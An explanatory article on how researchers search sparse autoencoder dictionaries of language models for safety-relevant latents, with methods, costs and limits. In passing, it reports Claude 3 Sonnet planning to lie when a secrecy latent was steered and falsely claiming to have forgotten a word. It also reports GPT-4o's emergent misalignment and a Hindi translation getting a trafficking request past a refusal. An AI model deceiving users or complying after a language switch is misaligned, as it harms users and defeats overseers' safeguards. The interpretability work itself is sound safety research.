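# Finding the few safety-relevant latents among millions in learned dictionaries

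## What a learned dictionary is and why it has to be searched

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts picked from a very large stock. Researchers call the parts latents (many papers say "features") and the whole stock a dictionary. One latent may become active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, another on bugs in computer code, and a few on flattery, secrecy or the making of biological weapons. AI safety researchers mostly want those last few. The largest published dictionaries hold tens of millions of latents, so nobody can find the relevant ones by reading through them all.

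### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn processes this list and adds its output to it. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, which is a point in a space with very many dimensions. Later layers work from these activations, so researchers look in them for the causes of an answer.

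Looking at individual neurons, the single computing units inside a layer, mostly fails to show what a language model is processing. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron, in a small model, that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron was active would therefore reveal very little about the text.

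*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. If a model has use for more concepts than it has neurons, and most concepts are absent from most text, training can give each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. An active concept then also registers faintly as many others, but the interference stays tolerable because few concepts are active at once. This arrangement is called superposition. To show that it can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were often active, but stored more of them, not all at right angles, when features were rare. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real language models.

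### How an SAE rewrites an activation

If concepts are directions, then the job is to find the directions. The version of the SAE below, in lighter notation than the original, comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper in which Anthropic first applied the method to one of its production models. The decoder half of the SAE rebuilds the activation:

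$$\hat{a} = c + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots + s_n d_n$$

Here $a$ is the activation, a vector of $D$ numbers, and $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt copy. The number of latents, $n$, is much larger than $D$. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent contributes to the sum whenever it is active. This direction is the same for every text, while the number $s_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ on this token. The vector $c$ is constant.

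The encoder half computes the strengths:

$$s_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot a - t_i)$$

$e_i$ is a list of $D$ encoder weights for latent $i$. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number in $a$ and adding up the products. $t_i$ is the latent's threshold, a single number. Taking the maximum with zero, known as ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero. A latent is therefore off, with a value of exactly zero, unless the sum of the products exceeds its threshold.

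Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss small:

$$L = \operatorname{mean}\Big[\,|a-\hat{a}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1|d_1| + s_2|d_2| + \dots + s_n|d_n|\big)\Big]$$

The mean runs over all the training activations, and vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term inside the brackets is the squared error of the copy. The second is a charge on every active latent, in proportion to its strength times the length of its decoder direction, and $\lambda$ sets the rate. Without that charge the SAE could spread an activation over thousands of weakly active latents, and nobody would be able to read the result. (The length of the decoder direction is in there to close a loophole. Otherwise training could make $s_i$ tiny and the direction very long, and so escape the charge without becoming any sparser.)

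OpenAI's dictionaries use a variant described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). It drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn in either version. Training needs "only unlabelled model activations", as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) puts it. Researchers find out afterwards what each latent responds to. For example, they found that latent number 24,580,545 in Anthropic's largest dictionary becomes active on passages about biding one's time and hiding one's strength. The latents also aren't simply copies of individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared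 a random sample of latents with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of the sample, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

Since each latent has a direction, a researcher can change it as well as read it. Ablation means setting a latent to zero, or to its average, and measuring how the output changes. This shows whether the model was relying on that latent for a given text. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's decoder direction while the model runs, even if the latent would otherwise be inactive. Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was held at ten times its highest observed value. It planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user when a latent for secrecy was held at five times its maximum.

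### How long the reading would take

Learned dictionaries were still small in 2023. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, which one person could read in about 67 hours at one minute each. Some researchers hoped for what they called enumerative safety, in which a complete list of a model's features, in terms a human can understand, would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* called this an ambitious dream and offered its method as a step towards it.

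A year later, dictionaries were too large for anyone to read every latent. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. About 2% of the latents in the small dictionary, 35% in the medium one and 65% in the large one were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million live latents in the large dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reduced the dead share to 7%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o, with 64 active on each token.

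At one minute per live latent and 2,000 working hours a year, a single reader would need:

| Dictionary | Latents | Alive | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | about 12 million | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | about 15 million | 124 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 million | at most 2.1 million | up to 17.5 |

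These figures understate the work, because a minute is only enough to skim some of the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Each dictionary also covers only one layer, and Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, so a concept may have no latent of its own. A team of a hundred people could still read the large Claude dictionary in a year, but they would have catalogued only one layer of a model that already had a successor.

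Such a search would also find few relevant latents. The appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists about ninety latents, from the small and the large dictionary, as potentially relevant to safety. They include latents for backdoors in code, insincere praise, people who fool others, and the engineering of viruses. The ninety make up roughly one in 140,000 of the live latents in those two dictionaries. These are only the ones the team found and chose to list, so the real number could be far higher.

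### Four signals to search by

Templeton and colleagues were the first to run into this problem at full scale. They wrote that their dictionaries held "too many features to inspect exhaustively", so they had to devise ways of searching. Mostly they wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which latents became active. They also filtered with sets of contrasting prompts, looked up latents whose decoder directions lay close to one already found, and ranked latents by their estimated effect on the next word. Most later work builds on one or more of four signals, which differ considerably in the resources they require.

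A language model can label a latent by reading a sample of the texts that activate it and writing a short description of what they have in common. Anyone can then search these labels by keyword. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the price at $200 per million latents, with an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, writing the labels. At that rate, labeling the 12 million live latents of the large Claude dictionary would cost $2,400. Checking whether the labels are accurate costs more. In the test Paulo and colleagues call detection, a model tries to tell from the label alone which texts activate the latent. With 100 texts per latent, this cost them $588 per 100,000 latents, which would be about $70,000 for the same 12 million.

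An **activation contrast** measures whether a latent is more active on one set of texts than on another, or in one model than in another on the same texts. The model processes each text once, and the encoder then computes the strength of every latent in the dictionary together. The compute required depends on the number of texts and hardly at all on the number of candidate latents, so a few dozen prompts can be enough to rank millions of latents.

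Attribution estimates how much a latent contributed to a particular output. It uses a gradient, and one backward pass covers all the latents that were active on the prompt. Ablation measures the contribution directly but needs a separate run of the model for each active latent at each position. In the Claude dictionaries, an average token had somewhat fewer than 300 active latents, so a 100-token prompt could require close to 30,000 runs.

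**Steering effect** is what the model does when someone turns a latent up or down. Measuring it requires generating complete replies for each latent separately, usually at several strengths, and having a grader (a language model with a written rubric) score them. This takes by far the most computation of the four, but it also bears most directly on behaviour, since a label or a contrast shows only what a latent correlates with. Templeton and colleagues warn that a model may contain knowledge about lies without being disposed to lie, so a latent that is active on stories about liars may reflect only that knowledge.

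Researchers therefore usually narrow the dictionary to a set of candidates with a measurement that takes little compute, then run the more compute-intensive test only on those. Wang and colleagues did this after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. To find the latents behind it, they ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of those 40, they tried fifteen strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. They ended with 10 latents.

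Even with one reply per prompt, steering with each latent in the dictionary at a single strength would have required generating and grading 92 million replies. Counted the same way, the two rounds of steering come to about 70,000 replies, roughly 1,300 times fewer.

Filtering saves computation, but a latent that the filter drops never gets the more compute-intensive test. How many relevant latents are lost depends on how well the filter agrees with that test, and filters vary widely in this. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the measured effect of ablation had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation strength. Selecting only the most active latents on those prompts would have missed much of what produced the answer.

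The GPT-4o search gives some idea of how much the cutoff can affect the results. Of the final ten latents, the one that steered most strongly towards misalignment was 10th in the activation ranking, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A cutoff at 100 would have excluded six of the ten before the steering stage. Wang and colleagues didn't steer with any latents below rank 1,000, so it is unknown how many effective ones were further down.

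## Deciding what to look for and whether the dictionary can contain it

A search can return only latents that the dictionary contains, even if it has no cutoff. It also needs a definition of a hit, and "safety-relevant latent" can mean that the latent represents a dangerous topic, that its activity predicts a behaviour, or that it causes the behaviour.

### Topic, prediction and cause

Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies differs from telling them, and this distinction separates the first claim from the other two. They expected any model trained on varied text to have latents for dangerous topics, because such text contains many betrayals, yes-men and killer robots. They thought the mere existence of these latents shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is.

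To show that a latent represents a topic, researchers look at the texts on which it is active. For each of four latents with simple meanings, Templeton's team had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for how well the text matched the proposed meaning. This tests whether the topic is present when the latent is active. The team had more trouble testing whether the latent is active whenever the topic is present, because that requires an unbiased supply of texts about the topic.

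To claim that a latent predicts a behaviour, a researcher needs records of what the model did. The researcher collects cases with and without the behaviour and checks whether the latent separates them, preferably on cases that weren't used to choose it. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters. They asked the model what each of 20 pornographic websites was for, 50 times per site, and compared the activity of three latents with the share of answers that mentioned adult content. The two mostly rose and fell together. But the model identified OnlyFans with high confidence while all three latents were barely active, so a monitor built on them would have missed that case.

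To show that a latent causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of its type. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. This shows that the latent can produce honesty in that setting, but not whether it does so without intervention. That caution applies even more to their experiment with a latent for hatred and slurs, in which Claude wrote racist screeds when they held the latent at 20 times its maximum. To find out what the model relies on in ordinary use, researchers have to ablate the latent on prompts where the behaviour occurs without steering.

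A latent's topic can be a poor guide even to the direction of its effect. On a request for instructions to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" was a general harm latent, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft and violence. It apparently helped produce the refusal on that prompt, although its topic makes it look dangerous.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

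### Rare concepts get no latent

A dictionary may have no latent for a concept, even if the model knows that concept. Templeton and colleagues tested this with the boroughs of London. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a borough, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Claude label them, and asked a human rater whether any label singled out that borough. The dictionary of 34 million latents had such a latent for only about 60% of the boroughs, although the model could list every borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them.

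Frequency explains much of the gap. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often their names occurred in text like the SAE's training data. Elements with frequent mentions almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

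$$f = \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that aren't dead. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is roughly one mention in every 12 million tokens.

The paper's example is a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for that concept, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, the full dictionary would hold 2.8 billion. The training text would also have to grow about 83 times, assuming that an SAE needs a fixed number of occurrences of a concept to learn it. Since training compute rises with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, training would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

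*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) offers a reason why frequency should matter so much. It treats training as the division of a fixed budget of $N$ latents among concepts, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error that remains on it. One more latent for concept $i$ is worth $p_i$ times the resulting drop in $L_i$. For the same drop, a concept seen once in a million tokens is therefore worth a thousand times more than one seen once in a billion, and a tenth latent for something common can be a better use of the budget than a first latent for something rare. (The model assumes that each latent serves a single concept and that concepts lie at right angles to one another. Neither holds exactly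 in practice.)

Deception in general is a common theme in text, so a large dictionary should have latents for it, as Claude's did. It is less likely to have latents for narrow concepts, such as an AI system hiding its aims from an evaluator or one particular step in altering a virus. How much less likely is hard to say, because the frequency rule comes from things with one-word names, and nobody can count the occurrences of an abstract concept by searching for a string. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes many rare concepts as "essentially invisible" in ordinary dictionaries and proposes training extra ones on text from a chosen domain, with deception among the intended uses.

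An empty search doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, and the boroughs are a counterexample. Several latents may express the concept jointly. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The concept may also sit in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, which could be as much as 35% of the variance in the Claude dictionaries. Or it may be arranged in a way that the SAE can't capture. In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that each type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged and systematically misses those arranged otherwise. A researcher who finds nothing should therefore check another way, such as by questioning the model or training a probe.

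### Concepts named in advance

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that showing the meaning of latents already found is the easier half of the problem. It argues that safety depends on the probability that the SAE finds a latent given that the latent is important, and it finds no evidence that dictionary learning can produce a "called-shot" latent, one that somebody named before looking. The post compares 22 safety latents that Anthropic listed from its one-million-latent dictionary with the list from its 34-million-latent dictionary. Seven had counterparts in the second list, but 15 did not, including latents for phishing, betrayal, and the enrichment steps in building a nuclear weapon.

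One commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were never exhaustive, and bet at 80% confidence that the larger dictionary contained matches for at least some of the fifteen. The author agreed this was plausible. The objection weakens the tally, which compares two hand-picked lists rather than the two dictionaries. Another reply accepted the problem and suggested training the SAE on many texts that show the concept.

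The objection is overstated for ordinary nouns. The boroughs, elements and cities were all concepts named in advance, and the dictionaries contained most of the common ones. The objection still applies to safety concepts, because the list of about ninety latents includes only successes. Without a count of the concepts that the team looked for but did not find, readers can't calculate a hit rate.

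Such a count would also need a baseline. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored how well latents matched annotated concepts in photographs, and included an untrained SAE. The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because the best match improves by chance when there are more candidates.

### One concept over several latents

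A concept common enough to appear in the dictionary may not appear as a single latent. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their small dictionary, two in the medium one and eleven in the large one. This is called feature splitting, and it does limited harm to a search. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with one latent for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for words that start with an upper-case "L", and anyone looking for "starts with L" would find both.

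Chanin's team also described a worse problem, which they named feature absorption. Another dictionary for the same model had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active, and it carried part of the "starts with S" direction. When the team removed that part from the latent, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer.

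When one concept implies another, the sparsity penalty favours a general latent that doesn't fire where the more specific one does. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" each have length 1 and lie at right angles. If the SAE uses a separate latent for each, the penalty on the word "short" is $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$. A single latent whose direction is the sum of the two gives an equally exact reconstruction, with a penalty of only $\lambda\sqrt{2}$, about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours using that single latent for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" latent off. Chanin and colleagues got the same result in a toy SAE with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but once feature 1 appeared only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present.

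In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead. "A is for Absorption" found this in all of the hundreds of SAEs it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. No single latent identified first letters as well as a probe did. These gaps are hard to notice because people usually judge a latent by the texts that activate it most, which leave out the texts it misses. A hypothetical latent for deception could look convincing and still fail to activate on tax fraud if a more specific latent covered those texts. The measurements concern spelling, and how much absorption affects safety concepts is an open question.

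Adding the absorbing latent to the search results won't necessarily recover the tokens that the general latent misses. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), absorption is spread over many latents, each accounting for only about 1% of those tokens. Some misses have a different cause. Of the Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that a probe classified correctly and the general latent missed, only 1 in 84 was a case of absorption; the model encoded their first letter weakly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a related instability, in which making a prompt more specific, for example by adding an adjective, switches off latents that were active before. SAEs designed to reduce absorption behave much the same way, so absorption can't be the whole explanation.

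Using many latents together avoids some of this. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues built classifiers on SAE latents for safety-critical tasks. The classifiers scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, and did better than classifiers built on the model's raw activations. This is encouraging for detection, but less so for finding a single latent for a concept.

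### Layer, width and training text

Researchers settle much of what a search can find when they train a dictionary or choose one to download. The layer affects how abstract the latents are. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected abstract concepts there. On some prompts, however, the latents that mattered for the output reflected only the wording of the input or the next word, and the team suspected that the interesting steps happened in earlier or later layers. Weng and colleagues traced an English request about child trafficking through five layers of Qwen. Latents in early layers responded to words for trade, family and sex, those at layer 17 to human trafficking, and those at the last layer to content that needs moderation. The model refused the English request, but when they put it in Hindi, the activation of one trafficking latent fell from 0.62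 to zero and the model complied.

A wider dictionary reaches rarer concepts. The two larger Claude dictionaries, for example, had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that many of the additional latents are only more selective versions of ones that a smaller dictionary already has. In its example, a latent for punctuation splits into separate ones for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for the general category, which may be the one that affects the model's behaviour. A small dictionary may well be the better place to look for a broad concept such as flattery; Anthropic found its latent for sycophantic praise in the smallest Claude dictionary.

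The training text determines which concepts are frequent enough to get a latent. Anthropic trained its SAEs on text without conversations between a user and an assistant, where most worrying behaviour would occur. The SAEs still generalised better than one might expect, since latents for dialogue and chatbots were active on such conversations and many latents responded to images. But a concept found mainly in an assistant's replies would have had little chance of getting a latent.

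### Comparing dictionaries before labelling them

Weng and colleagues turned the choice of dictionary into a measurement. They trained several SAEs at layer 17 of Qwen on queries and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism, each with 20,480 latents, and varied $k$, the number of latents active on each token. They then took 10,000 queries on the four topics and had a language model rewrite each one without the sensitive concept, changing as little else as possible. For latent $i$ they computed

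$$q_i = \frac{\text{pairs where } i \text{ is active on the original and silent on the rewrite}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

separately for each topic, and counted the latents with $q_i$ above 0.25. This count takes no labelling, so it is a cheap way to compare dictionaries. To see whether it was any good, they also went through with the labelling and counted the safety latents each dictionary really yielded:

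| Activations used | $k$ | Squared error of the copy | Latents with $q_i$ above 0.25 | Safety latents after labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

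The MLP is the block of neurons inside a layer, and its output is what that block adds to the residual stream. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error had no safety latents, so choosing by that measure would have picked the worst dictionary for this purpose. Weng and colleagues attribute this to safety topics taking up a small part of the activation space, and to fewer latents specialising in them as $k$ grows.

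The quick count ranks the dictionaries almost as the full labelling does, partly because both depend on a contrast between original and rewritten queries. A latent reached the labelling stage only if at least 75% of the queries that activated it were originals and it was active on at least 20% of the originals in its category. With 2,000 latents active on every token, few stay inactive throughout a rewritten query, which may explain some of the collapse to zero. The residual stream also did worse than the MLP output at the same $k$, but its reconstruction was far less accurate, so the comparison is weak evidence about which location is better in general.

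The finished collection has 1,758 labelled latents from five layers. Weng and colleagues cut the cost of checking the labels by about 55% by having a reasoning model predict activity for eight segments of a query instead of every token. The resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the full method. Nearly all the evidence concerns topics. They steered with only a few of the latents and describe their analyses as mainly correlational. They also say the collection doesn't yet cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals. This would be harder to add than another topic. A language model can remove the bomb from a query about bombs and leave the rest unchanged, but a deceptively aligned reply may contain no words that distinguish it from an honest one.

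## Searching the automated labels

The easiest way to look for a latent that represents deception is to search the automated labels for "deception". Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent of many open dictionaries, offers such a search, and it takes seconds. But the results can only be as good as the labels, and a language model wrote each label after seeing a few dozen short text excerpts.

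### How a label is made and scored

Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and marked which tokens it was active on and how strongly. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description of the latent from these excerpts. Given excerpts such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", it described words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

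The next step is to test the description on other excerpts. In the original test, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised for neurons in 2023, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the unit will be on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that only ask whether the latent is active at all, and compared several of them with human ratings of 81 labels:

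| Test | What the scorer does with the label | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the strength on every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the excerpts that activate the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Measures how close label and excerpt are in meaning | about $50 | 0.32 |

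Scoring the 12 million live latents of the large Claude dictionary by simulation would cost about $430,000 at that rate. The cheaper tests also complement one another, because a label that describes the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

Even an imprecise label can score well, because the excerpts that don't activate the latent are usually random. For a fraud latent, almost any label about crime or betrayal would separate the activating excerpts from random web pages, so the score wouldn't show whether the latent responds to deception in particular or to court reporting.

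In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers audit the labels of a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Each latent had three labels from different language models, and each label had three scores. The researchers judged between 45% and 51% of the latents to be well explained. Most of the others were noisy, meaning their excerpts had no pattern to describe. When Kim and colleagues used score thresholds instead of the researchers' judgment, they classified 58% of the noisy latents in their reference set as well explained.

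The "about half" figure is rough because each researcher gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 latents, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. The classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with the reference set, which one author made with help from a language model. The finding about noisy latents matters more for a search, since a noisy latent with a confident label is the kind of false hit that a score should catch.

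### Keywords and embeddings

A keyword search returns every label that contains the word. It takes little work once the labels exist, but it misses relevant latents when the model that wrote the labels used a different word. A search for "deception" doesn't match a label that mentions only secrecy, and one latent that researchers called "provocative" had an automated label about political argument.

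An embedding search gets around part of this. An embedding model turns each label into a vector $l$ and the query into a vector $q$, and the program sorts the labels by

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot l}{|q|\,|l|}$$

which is highest when the two vectors point the same way. "Secrecy" should then come out close to "deception". Paulo and colleagues put the price of embedding at $0.13 per million tokens, so if a label averages 25 tokens, the labels for 12 million latents would cost about $40 to embed. Each later query costs next to nothing. The real expense is the researcher's time, because a broad query can return hundreds of plausible latents and somebody has to check them.

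Neither kind of search can make up for a label that is wrong or incomplete.

### Strong activations, short excerpts and web text

Many labelling pipelines show the language model only the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces concise, specific labels that fit strong activations well but weak ones badly. Sampling texts from the whole range of activations gave better scores on average, but some of those labels were too broad to be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reported a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64 for its labels, so their predictions of activity were usually right, but they missed about a third of the cases in which the latent was active.

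Other labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labelled as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the latent, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses both examples to promote a rival labelling method, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) first found the latents that best classified various datasets, then had GPT-4o label them. Some of those labels were also wrong. The latent chosen for telling whether a historical figure was male had a label about references to women, which was accurate, but nobody looking for that latent would have searched for it.

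A latent with a correct label can still miss some text that expresses the labeled concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. A latent that looks interpretable on its strongest examples may drop out on a paraphrase of a text because its strength on the original was close to the cutoff. This happened mostly to rare latents, and latents for narrow safety concepts are likely to be rare.

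Automated labels also depend on the text used to find examples of each latent's activity. Of the 131,000 latents in one Gemma dictionary, 15% were never active on Paulo and colleagues' web sample, which left no examples to label them from. On a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, that fell to 1%. If the examples come from web pages, a latent that is active mainly when an assistant talks to a user may get no label, or one that describes the closest web text.

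For deception, the short excerpts may be the worst of these problems. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token excerpts to miss latents that depend on longer contexts. Whether "I am a Liberal" is a lie depends on what the speaker was told earlier, perhaps several pages back. Suppose a model had a latent for claims it has evidence against. The labelling model would be given confident statements with nothing else in common and might well label the latent "assertions" or "political affiliation", so a search for "lying" would miss it.

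Several groups have tried to make labels more reliable by testing them during writing. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't. *SAGE* (2025) has an agent propose several explanations and revise them against the latent's measured activity, partly to catch latents that respond to more than one pattern. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes texts that should activate the latent, texts that shouldn't, borderline cases and deliberate traps, then runs them through the SAE. By default it stops after three rounds, or earlier if the label reaches 80% accuracy and the agent reports enough confidence. This is a sensible way to check a few dozen search hits, but all three methods examine only what activates a latent.

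### Labels from what a latent does to the output

The text that activates a latent can be very different from the latent's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and that makes words about war more likely. A label must include both facts to show that the latent promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

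They proposed two ways of labelling a latent by its effect. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It sends the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ straight to the last step of the model, where activations become scores for the next token:

$$w = U \,\operatorname{norm}(d_i)$$

Here $\operatorname{norm}$ is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, $U$ is the matrix that turns an activation into one score per vocabulary token, and $w$ is the resulting list of scores. A language model writes the label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, holds the latent at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and bases the label on the tokens whose scores change most.

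Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, they amplified the latent while the model generated text, did the same with two random latents, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the label, a choice that random guessing would get right a third of the time.

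Across thousands of latents and neurons from four models, labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. But the judge matched the combined label to the right text only about 66% of the time for directions in the residual stream, and 45% to 50% of the time for directions in the MLP. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy, but a failure rate of a third or more is still high.

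They also used the output labels to look for inputs that would activate latents listed as dead on Neuronpedia. This worked for 62% of the residual-stream latents they tried and 9% of the MLP latents. Most of the latents they activated needed only a start-of-text marker and one suitable token. These latents can therefore be active, but the test doesn't show that they do anything in ordinary text.

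Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the same idea into a filter. They take the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, raise the latent sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{raised}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed of those tokens, $r$ is its rank among all the tokens and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A high score means that the latent really does push the model towards the words its direction suggests. High scores on this measure rarely went together with high scores on the corresponding input measure. One latent that promoted "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero.

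The filter improves steering, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On AxBench, a public test of steering methods, the published scores for SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B were 0.19 at layer 20 and 0.14 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47 with the filter, about three times as high. Their own setup without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter itself improved scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored 1.07.

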